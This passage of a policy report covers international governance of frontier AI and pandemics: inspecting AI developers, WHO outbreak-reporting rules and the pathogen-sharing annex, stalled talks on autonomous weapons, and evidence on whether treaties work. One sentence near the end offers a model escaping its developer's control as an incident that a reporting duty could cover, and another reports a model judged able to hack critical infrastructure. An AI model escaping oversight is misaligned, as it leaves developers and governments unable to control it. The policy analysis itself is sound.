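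Military sites are the hardest case. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work. Inspecting an army's AI systems may expose its secrets, whereas counting its warheads reveals much less. They advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors can visit the data centres without entering those sites. A government that wanted to avoid inspection could instead build its data centres on sensitive sites.

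### Evaluators and inspectors

Some AI companies already let outsiders examine their models. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the British government's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body with access to assess it. Within a week, the institute publicly warned that the model could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. This is good evidence that outside experts can quickly produce a useful public finding, and that a company will accept a finding that makes its product look dangerous.

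The AI Security Institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, so the companies could end it. A treaty inspector would need a legal right to enter and to return, even after an unwelcome report.

An evaluator assesses how dangerous a model provided by the company is, while an inspector also has to find out whether the company has models it hasn't disclosed. That requires a list of all the company's chips and training runs, and the freedom to choose which to check. Experience testing models is little help with this, and accountants or customs officers may be better at it.

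The inspector's findings would go to rival governments and might lead to sanctions. Anthropic can trust a British institute partly because the United States and Britain are allies. It would be unlikely to give a Chinese official the same access, and a Chinese developer would be just as unlikely to give it to an American. The evidence therefore has to convince people who distrust the inspector, which is why so much of the research is about fingerprints, seals and enclaves. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that such tools could show that a developer is following the rules without exposing its secrets.

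An inspectorate would have trouble keeping up with AI even if it had all these powers. AMC Insights (2026) notes that the OPCW's chemical weapons inspectors can still largely use procedures from 1997, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. It also attributes a loss of expertise at the OPCW to the seven-year limit on staff contracts. A treaty on AI would have to let inspectors revise their methods without every member state ratifying each change, and provide salaries that compete with those at the companies they inspect.

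## Do governments share what they know about dangerous pathogens?

A government that refuses inspections might still tell other countries what it knows. People often call information sharing the easiest task for an international body, because every country gains from early warnings and none has to open its laboratories. WHO has been trying it the longest. Its members are legally required to report dangerous outbreaks, whereas the BWC's yearly declarations are only a political commitment.

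Nearly all of WHO's experience is with natural outbreaks, but the first reports of an engineered pandemic would come from the same hospitals and go through the same officials.

### The 24-hour rule

The duty to report comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). WHO's members rewrote the Regulations in 2005, two years after China had concealed the early spread of SARS. When officials learn of an outbreak, they have to ask four questions:

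- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

The International Health Regulations require governments to ask four questions about a disease outbreak: whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and whether there is a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on international travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. Governments must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and any new type of human influenza.

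The 24-hour deadline for alerting WHO starts when officials assess the event, not when the first case occurs. Under a separate provision, countries should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. A government that works quickly should therefore alert WHO within about three days, but a government that delays the assessment can also delay the deadline.

The Regulations also require governments to share information about unusual events "irrespective of origin or source". This would cover laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, so a government might have to report its own mistake.

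WHO can follow up news reports and tips from doctors without waiting for an official notification. It can ask the government to confirm them, and the government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government then refuses WHO's help, WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

In September 2019 WHO heard unofficially about suspected Ebola cases in Tanzania. The government said it had ruled out Ebola but did not share its test results, and WHO took the unusual step of complaining publicly, to little effect. In January 2025 WHO warned other countries of suspected cases in Tanzania of Marburg, a related virus. The health minister denied there were any, but six days after the warning the president confirmed an outbreak.

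### What changed in 2024

The amendments that WHO's members adopted in 2024 took effect in September 2025 for the countries that had not rejected them. They created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which WHO (2025) defines as an international emergency caused by a communicable disease. The disease must be, or be at high risk of, spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems, and causing major social or economic disruption. It must also need rapid international action.

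The amendments also made "equity and solidarity" a principle of the Regulations, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* explains, and gave WHO a role in helping countries obtain vaccines and drugs. A new committee of member states will help governments apply the rules, but it cannot punish governments that break them.

The reporting duty barely changed. The amended text published by the Council of the EU still gives governments 24 hours from their own assessment to report. In 2022 the United States proposed a stricter rule that would have given a government 48 hours to accept WHO's help before WHO had to tell other countries what it knew, but the final version left this out.

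### The cost of reporting

A country that reports an outbreak suffers economic losses immediately, while most of the benefit goes to other countries. In 1994, after India reported plague in the city of Surat, airlines cancelled flights and buyers refused Indian goods. The outbreak killed about 50 people, and estimates of the economic losses run to well over $1 billion.

South Africa had a similar experience in November 2021, when its scientists identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19 and the government told WHO. Within days Britain, the United States, the EU and many others had restricted travel from southern Africa. Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, so the variant had already spread beyond southern Africa. Paramoer (2026), in *Africa should protect the value of its pathogen data*, writes that South Africa received "no benefits, only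 blowback".

The Regulations are supposed to prevent this. A government that goes beyond WHO's advice and significantly interferes with travel must have scientific grounds and send its reasons to WHO within 48 hours. WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot overturn the ban. A country that reports an outbreak therefore takes a risk for everyone else, and the Regulations cannot protect it from the consequences.

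Even so, South Africa has continued to share. Daily Maverick's *Hantavirus shows wisdom of South Africa's position on pathogen access* (2026) reports that when passengers from a cruise ship fell ill with hantavirus in 2026, South African scientists immediately began sequencing the virus and officials sent data to WHO. This counts against the idea that travel bans make countries stop reporting, though South Africa has unusually strong laboratories and a scientific community used to publishing. Governments that respond to bans by staying silent are also much harder to count.

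### Indonesia and the bird flu samples

Vaccine makers need warning of an outbreak and the virus itself, or at least its genetic sequence. A country may refuse to share either if it expects nothing in return.

In 2007 Indonesia, which had recorded more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, largely stopped sending samples to WHO's network of influenza laboratories. Countries had sent samples to the network for decades. Indonesia stopped after it learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking. It expected to be unable to buy enough of that vaccine in a pandemic.

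Critics accused Indonesia of putting the whole world at risk by withholding virus samples, since scientists need recent ones to see whether a virus is becoming more dangerous. But Indonesia's fear of being left without vaccines was reasonable. When a different influenza virus caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine.

WHO's members took four years to settle the dispute. In 2011 they adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which uses two standard contracts. In one, laboratories in WHO's network agree to share samples with each other. The other covers companies that want samples from the network, and it requires vaccine makers to choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine to WHO or reserving at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also contribute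 to an annual fund of $28 million, which pays mostly for better laboratories and surveillance.

The framework restored a system that a single government had disrupted, and it led large companies to sign binding contracts before a pandemic. No influenza pandemic has happened since, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver while their home governments were demanding the same doses. The framework is also limited to influenza viruses with pandemic potential, and its contracts cover physical samples, which a company may never need if it makes a vaccine from a published sequence.

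### What China reported about COVID-19

WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of the city's health commission, not from the Chinese government. WHO asked for confirmation on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. Meanwhile, Wuhan police had reprimanded doctors who warned their colleagues. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January.

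China could have shared the virus's genetic sequence sooner. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but the government had told them not to publish without permission. On 11 January Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, released the sequence through an Australian colleague. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification", and the government sent its own sequences to WHO at about the same time.

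Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health used the sequence immediately, settling the design of their vaccine on 13 January without a sample of the virus. The delay therefore set back work on tests and vaccines by at least a week, and it ended because one scientist defied his government.

The International Health Regulations provide no penalty for governments that withhold information about outbreaks. Officials in Wuhan seem to have withheld information about COVID-19 because they feared blame and public alarm. Offering China vaccine doses would not have removed those fears, and China could develop its own vaccines.

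### The inquiry into the origin of COVID-19

The same secrecy has hampered the search for where the virus came from. In early 2021 an international team spent four weeks in China on a joint study with Chinese scientists, including a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. The team called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but Tedros said the possibility needed more investigation. In July WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China refused.

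WHO then set up a standing group of outside experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). SAGO has depended on what Chinese scientists choose to release. In March 2023 it examined genetic data from the Wuhan market that China's disease control agency had just posted, three years after the samples were taken. Photographs showed that traders had sold raccoon dogs, which can catch SARS-CoV-2, at the stalls where the samples were taken. WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* treats this as further evidence that animals at the market could have infected people, but not as proof.

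According to WHO, SAGO's main report, published in June 2025, concluded that the weight of available evidence suggests the virus passed to humans from bats, either directly or through another animal. China had still not shared information about the Wuhan laboratories, details of the animals sold in the city's markets, or the hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients that WHO wanted.

The missing material makes the conclusion less certain. Scientists had market samples and early case records to support an animal origin, but almost nothing they could use to test the idea of a laboratory accident. SAGO's chair said the group could neither investigate nor exclude that idea.

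Other governments besides China have also withheld information about the origin of SARS-CoV-2. *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre in Minnesota, reports that Tedros had asked other governments for their intelligence reports on the origin and that neither WHO nor SAGO had seen them. The CIA had announced in January 2025 that it leaned towards a laboratory origin, with low confidence. Without the underlying data, outside scientists cannot tell how much weight to give such a judgment.

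### Asking to see a laboratory

WHO can offer to help a government assess an outbreak on site, but the government can refuse. WHO has no general right to visit laboratories, read their records or interview their staff.

Smallpox is a well-known exception. The last declared stocks of the virus are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and WHO teams inspect the safety of both every two years. Both governments accept the inspections because WHO's members agreed to let them keep the virus under WHO's supervision. The arrangement works, but it covers only two declared sites, and both governments want to show that they are careful.

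The Pandemic Agreement would not change this. Article 4 would require each party to draw up pandemic prevention plans that cover laboratory safety and security. However, each government would do this under its own law and "subject to the availability of resources", and any international guidelines would be non-binding. If a laboratory accidentally released an engineered virus, WHO would still need the government's permission to enter.

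### The bargain in the Pandemic Agreement

The agreement instead addresses the problem that Indonesia raised. Its Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) annex would extend the influenza bargain to other pathogens. Article 12 puts sharing pathogens and sharing the resulting products "on an equal footing" (WHO, 2025).

In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20% of its vaccines, tests and drugs against the pathogen available to WHO as it produces them. It would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices. A company that made 50 million doses a month would aim to set aside 10 million for WHO, at least 5 million of them free. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

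The phrase "as it makes them" matters because, in 2021, most poor countries had to wait until rich ones had filled their orders. Africa has about 17% of the world's people but received less than 3% of the vaccine supply, according to Capital FM's *African Groups Warn Open Pathogen Access Route Could Undercut Benefit-Sharing* (2026). Getting a fifth of production from the first month would be a big improvement, though African countries would have to share it with every other country in need.

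The 20% applies only in a pandemic emergency. For a lesser international emergency, such as the 2026 Ebola outbreak, the agreement leaves the terms to the annex. Developing countries want guaranteed supplies in these lesser emergencies too, because early vaccination could stop an outbreak from becoming a pandemic.

The bargain gives a poor country a reason to share samples, but it does not compensate countries for travel bans and does little to stop a government that wants to hide its own failure. China belongs to the Group for Equity, the 33 countries that, along with the African Group, press hardest for benefit sharing. Better access to vaccines would still not have given China a reason to open the Wuhan laboratories.

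### Who signs a contract, and when

All the main parties accept the 20% target but disagree about how to make it enforceable and who should control the data. The African Group consists of WHO's 47-member African region plus Egypt, Somalia and Sudan.

| Question | African Group | European Union | Drug industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do duties begin? | When anyone obtains a sample or sequence | At different points, depending on the user and the purpose | Companies need flexibility over how they contribute |
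| Who holds the data? | Countries or regional centres | Existing laboratories and databases, under shared rules | Existing international databases, with rapid and open access |
| Who pays? | Users make regular payments | Some financial contributions | No mandatory payments |

Under the African Group's proposed "federated model", pathogens and raw data would stay in the country or region they came from. Manufacturers would have to accept the data holder's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The group has argued that universities and public laboratories should also sign, according to the Daily Maverick article.

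The reasoning is that a country loses its bargaining power once a sequence is public. Paramoer gives the example of Inmazeb, an Ebola treatment that the American company Regeneron developed using sequence data from a patient in Guinea in 2014. The company earned substantial revenue from public funds for the drug, but she says Guinea never benefited.

The EU prefers a "hybrid model", which would connect existing laboratories and databases and offer several routes to access. Its negotiator, Americo Zampetti, called the demand for contracts a "transactional approach" and said that ideology was holding the agreement "hostage" (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). Indonesia replied, on behalf of the Group for Equity, that it was not unusual to want to know what each side had committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite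 Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

The two plans are more alike than the speeches suggest. Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), a briefing for a German political foundation, finds that both include binding contracts, a laboratory network coordinated by WHO and a permanent identifier that links each sequence to the sample it came from. The EU objects to contracts that apply in full to every user from the first day of research. It fears they would slow scientists, burden small companies and push users to get data elsewhere.

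A virus that spreads widely soon reaches countries that publish sequences freely, and a company could often take the data from one of them. In a pandemic, control over samples therefore gives a country real bargaining power for only a few weeks. This power lasts longer for diseases like Ebola and Marburg, which mostly occur in a few African countries. Pakistan responds that data "available somewhere" is no substitute for quick, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share more readily if they can see what they get in return.

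The stronger solution is to have companies sign before any outbreak, as influenza vaccine makers already do. A contract that covers all future pandemics does not depend on proving which sequence a company used. Developing countries have proposed a similar arrangement, in which manufacturers would pay a subscription to take part. But companies would still need a reason to join, and they would have less reason if they could get data free elsewhere.

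Registering users of the databases would also leave a record of who downloaded a dangerous sequence, which might help investigators after a deliberate release. The record would be much less useful for older viruses such as the 1918 influenza, whose sequence has been public for years.

The drug industry wants the least demanding system. IFPMA (2025), the international federation of research-based drug companies, asked for "free and unhindered access to pathogens" and a formal role for industry in running the system. Its *Statement 6 July 2026* (2026) supported the share of production set aside for WHO but warned that mandatory payments would discourage companies from working on diseases that already attract little investment. It also argued that the main obstacles have been money, regulation and delivery rather than supply.

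That last claim does not fit 2021, when poor countries waited for doses that did not exist or that other governments had bought. It fits 2022 better, when doses were plentiful but many countries struggled to deliver them. The warning about investment is more convincing, since a vaccine for a rare disease may never make a profit. The federation also said scientists had faced more restrictions on data during the 2026 Ebola response than in earlier outbreaks. If so, some countries may already be holding back data while they wait for a deal, though the federation did not say how much work the restrictions had delayed.

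### When to report a pathogen that has infected nobody

The annex could also create a duty to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy group that supports the developing countries, describes this proposal. The EU wants to prevent governments from keeping quiet about such a pathogen because it poses no immediate danger.

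Other countries answer that they want to assess the risk first, because a new virus found in a remote animal population may threaten nobody. The 24-hour rule has the same loophole. But a duty to report every discovery would expose a country to travel bans over a virus that had never infected anyone.

Negotiators broadly agree that a country would first identify the pathogen and assess the risk, then notify WHO, share the material through authorised laboratories and attach an identifier. They have not agreed that any of these steps should be a legal duty. One developing-country delegate told Ramakrishnan that his group could not accept a duty to share while rich countries refused contracts and early benefits.

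### The missed deadline

The negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by WHO's annual assembly in May 2026, but could not agree on a text. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* lists supplies during lesser emergencies, licences for other manufacturers and payments linked to revenue as the main unresolved points. On 22 May the assembly gave them another year. It also told them to work on "legally binding contracts", which makes a purely voluntary system less likely.

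A Daily Maverick article called the missed deadline "a good thing" because the proposed text gave developing countries little certainty of getting vaccines. Holding out has probably strengthened their position on contracts. But the delay also holds up the Pandemic Agreement's undisputed provisions on surveillance and laboratory safety. The Independent Panel, which reviewed the response to COVID-19, argues in *The events of 2026 show why the world cannot wait* (2026) that the Ebola outbreak exposed the same gaps that the agreement is meant to close.

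The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026. WHO reported "significant progress" on both access and benefits, and the negotiators scheduled further sessions for January, February and March 2027, according to Boursorama (2026), a French website that carried an AFP report. The negotiators kept the target of May 2027. Official reports of progress are a poor guide here, since Mondaq's *The Pathogen Access And Benefit Sharing (PABS) Impasse* (2026) points out that earlier rounds also brought reports of strong progress while the basic division remained. The more concrete sign of movement is that both sides have now proposed detailed models.

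If the assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, the agreement will take effect only after 60 ratifications, according to MyJoyOnline. The United States has left WHO and is unlikely to ratify it, although American companies could in principle still sign contracts with WHO directly. The 2025 resolution urges governments to follow the agreement voluntarily if a pandemic emergency comes before it takes effect.

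## Can international rules be made in time?

If WHO's members finish the PABS annex in May 2027, they will have worked on the Pandemic Agreement for more than five years before any state can sign it. Talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval, have gone on for more than twice as long without producing a treaty. But governments can move much faster, as they did when they agreed on a duty to report nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster.

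### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties can add a protocol, meaning a set of rules on a new type of weapon, but they last did so in 2003.

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By the 2021 review conference, most countries attending wanted to start negotiating a treaty. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for stopping them. The conference gave the expert group ten more days of meetings instead.

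In 2023 the parties asked the group to agree on "elements" of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, and in September 2026 it adopted by consensus a text that calls for human judgement and control over the weapons. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the United Nations' transcript of a preparatory meeting. According to the news site RBC-Ukraine, the United States and Russia spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before an attack.

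The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year, while the United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). It then held up formal sessions for much of the week because it did not want observers such as the EU to take part, according to Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026). At 4:30 on Saturday morning the delegations agreed to give the expert group two more years. The group will report in 2028, and its task is to "elaborate" an agreement because some governments refused the word "negotiate".

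Russia led the resistance to binding rules. A Brazilian diplomat told reporters that "some people are hiding behind Russia", and two EU diplomats said the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also opposed such rules.

Russia says that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. On that view, delaying new rules does no harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross responds that the laws of war depend on a commander who can be held responsible for an unlawful attack, and that a machine cannot be. Changing the voting rule would not settle this disagreement, but requiring consensus lets states that oppose new rules block them.

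### Where the time goes

In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries that wanted new law on autonomous weapons. By August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 130, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This support changed little in Geneva because decisions there require consensus.

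Negotiators also tend to treat a treaty as a package, in which no part is agreed until delegations accept the whole. This lets them trade concessions. In the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, naval powers secured passage through narrow straits, and coastal states gained rights over fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from their coasts. But the talks lasted nine years, and the treaty took another twelve to enter into force. Packages also let one dispute hold up everything else. The dispute over the PABS annex has delayed the Pandemic Agreement, and a single dispute could still delay the BWC Working Group's nearly finished report.

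Many countries have too few diplomats to keep up with all the negotiations. The latest round of talks on the PABS annex ended on 13 November 2026, the weapons conference opened on 16 November, and the BWC Working Group's last session starts on 7 December. A small country may rely on the same two or three people in Geneva to cover all of these, as well as trade and human rights. When talks run through the night, governments that can send a second team have an advantage.

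The negotiators also spend little time in formal meetings. The group on autonomous weapons met formally for the equivalent of six working weeks in three years, and the convention's 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. More meeting days would cost little compared with most other remedies, but they would not help with a government that is deliberately stalling.

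Ratification is the last step. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would take effect six months after 20 states had accepted it. The 2003 protocol, on unexploded munitions, took effect three years after it was adopted. At the same pace, a text adopted in 2028 would take effect in 2031, 17 years after the first expert meeting. Ratification can also stall. States adopted a ban on nuclear test explosions in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have all ratified it, and several have not. The Security Council can skip ratification, as it did with Resolution 1540, but only if no permanent member vetoes the resolution.

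### The pace of AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would become roughly 11 to 64 times longer during a 24-month negotiation. If the best model could complete a two-hour task when the talks opened, the best model at their close could complete one of about 22 hours at the slower rate, or 128 hours, more than three working weeks, at the faster rate.

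The measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it, not the time the AI spends on it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

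So a 64-fold increase does not make a model 64 times more dangerous or useful. Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark suggests, citing figures from inside OpenAI and Google. METR's latest tests include tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

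The projection also assumes that the trend continues. It held from 2019 to 2025, when METR (2026) measured a doubling about every seven months. That is about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, while the Geneva talks were under way. But the longest tasks are hard to measure. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By May 2026 it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used longer tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but still found that the abilities involved in AI research were getting harder to measure.

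The figure is most useful for deciding what to put in a treaty. A rule based on what models can do when negotiations begin, such as a list of dangerous abilities or a set of tests, will probably be out of date when they end. A duty to report serious incidents, or to let outsiders test a model before release, would stay relevant much longer. Delay creates a different problem for autonomous weapons, because armies that already depend on them will be less willing to give them up. Individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some of these weapons, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told NPR in a report republished by KPBS.

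An outbreak of an engineered pathogen can cross the world in weeks, so any rules on sharing samples or vaccines have to be in force before it begins.

### Two fast agreements

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. That summer, experts in Vienna spent four weeks drafting one convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and another on helping countries respond to them. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September. The notification convention took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

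Radiation had fallen on much of Europe, causing widespread alarm. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had reason to repair his country's reputation and proposed a warning system. The drafters could also build on guidelines that the IAEA had published the year before. Above all, the convention required little of governments. A government has to tell affected countries and the IAEA when and where an accident happened and what it released, but it does not have to change a reactor or admit an inspector. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons.

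A convention on the safety of the reactors themselves took until 1994. The disaster, the agency and most of the governments were the same, so the difference in speed probably came from how much each text required of the governments.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to it 28 months after British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, backed international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. The original protocol covered only eight chemicals. Its members agreed to stop trading in them with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

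The process took longer than those 28 months. Scientists had warned about CFCs in 1974, governments had been negotiating since 1982, and they had signed a general convention on the ozone layer two months before the discovery of the ozone hole was published. But governments accepted large cuts before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole, which is a useful precedent for AI.

| Agreement | Starting point | Text adopted | In force |
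|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 |
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone hole reported, May 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Landmine ban | Canada's call for a treaty, October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 |
| Cluster munitions ban | Oslo conference, February 2007 | May 2008 | August 2010 |
| Nuclear safety | Chernobyl, April 1986 | June 1994 | October 1996 |
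| Autonomous weapons | First expert meeting, 2014 | Not before 2028 | Unknown |

Even the Montreal Protocol would be slow compared with AI progress. Countries adopted it in September 1987, 28 months after a paper reported the Antarctic ozone hole. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it would double four to seven times in 28 months, making the tasks 16 to 128 times longer.

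Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers, but it has no obvious substitute. DuPont could replace CFCs with another product, while a company that stopped training frontier models would have nothing comparable to sell. Governments are also not equally alarmed about AI. Trump said in September that he wanted to leave it exactly where it was. Even when alarm is shared, it is not enough by itself. COVID-19 frightened every government, but the treaty that followed is still unfinished, largely because it is meant to settle who gets vaccines as well as who reports what.

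The best candidate for a fast AI agreement is therefore a duty to warn other countries about serious incidents, such as a model that escapes its developer's control. The channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September could be a start. Such a duty, like the Chernobyl convention, would help other countries react but would not make an accident less likely.

### Ways to write rules faster

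Governments can put the lasting duties in a main treaty and the details in an annex that is easier to change. The Montreal Protocol works partly like this. If its members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the change binds all of them without a new ratification. They have never needed to vote, perhaps because members know a vote is possible. In 1990 they turned the original 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later they moved the date to 1996.

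An AI treaty could require developers to test their models and leave the choice of tests to an annex. National parliaments would lose some control, as they do when WHO amends its health regulations. The main treaty would also have to be able to take effect without the annex, which the Pandemic Agreement cannot do.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have already considered majority voting. Under Article 8 of the weapons convention, a majority of the parties, currently 65, can call a conference to negotiate a protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. However, states adopted the original convention by consensus, and Article 8 requires the conference to adopt protocols in the same way, so opponents could still try to block the result.

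The alternative is to negotiate outside the forum, as supporters of the landmine and cluster munitions bans did. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out in November that states agreed the cluster munitions ban in 15 months. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because they fear Russia. The Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, In den Bosch, told Reuters in March that a breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons was a risk if the Geneva talks failed. Majority voting leaves out the countries that most need to be bound. For frontier AI, those would include at least the United States, which voted against even an advisory panel.

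Standing scientific panels can shorten the wait for evidence, as the UN AI Panel hopes to do by issuing short briefs between its yearly reports. Briefs written in weeks will be less thorough, and they speed up only the evidence, not the decisions that follow. The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to review its limits at least every four years using scientific assessments, so new findings reach people with the power to act on them, whereas the UN panel's reports go to a Dialogue that can only discuss them.

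Governments could also agree in advance what they will do if a danger sign appears. They might decide now that if an agreed test shows a model can help beginners build a pathogen, its developer must stop the release until independent experts have examined it. Governments may accept such a rule more easily before they know whose company it will affect, and they would not have to negotiate during an emergency. But they would give up the freedom to judge each case individually, and a badly chosen test could halt a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Anthropic found it hard to decide whether its own model had reached the CB-2 threshold, even with full access to it.

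Someone also has to declare that the warning sign has appeared. If that takes consensus, one government can block the response. WHO avoids this problem by letting its director-general declare a health emergency after taking expert advice, but the declaration leads only to recommendations. Giving a similar official the power to stop the release of an AI model would require the United States and China to let an outsider overrule their companies.

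## Do international rules change what states and companies do?

Even a rule that governments agree on in time may change nothing, because governments sometimes promise what they were going to do anyway and sometimes break their promises. To measure a rule's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, and they disagree about how to do that.

### What studies of treaties have found

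Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, made the broadest attempt so far to measure what treaties achieve. Over ten years they searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail to combine, a team member said in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, and they covered 53 treaties.

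The studies covered outcomes as different as pollution, child labour and trade, so the team made the results comparable by converting each one to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty. A Z-statistic above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to arise by chance. The team then pooled the results for six areas: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance.

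Only the trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including a rise in child labour. Joining the main postwar trade agreement was associated with less child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

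The team also compared four design features in the treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight bodies, transparency requirements, and enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations had a measurable effect, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not, and there were signs that larger negotiating groups produced weaker treaties.

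These results are discouraging for most current plans for AI and pandemics. The framework Guterres wants relies on common tests and transparency, the Pandemic Agreement has no penalties for governments that break it, and both come from large UN forums.

The effects of treaties were largest when researchers measured from the date of signing, much smaller when they measured from ratification, and absent when they measured from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think this could mean that negotiating and signing a treaty influences governments more than the legal duty does. If so, the Global Dialogue might have some effect even if it never produces a treaty. But governments may also sign treaties when they were already about to change their policies.

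### Easy promises

That last problem affects the whole field, because governments choose which treaties to join. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes the classic argument about it. Many scholars had noticed that states usually keep their treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that punishment was unnecessary. The paper argues that states may comply because their treaties require little of them, just as a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals may still play few wrong notes because it has switched to easier music.

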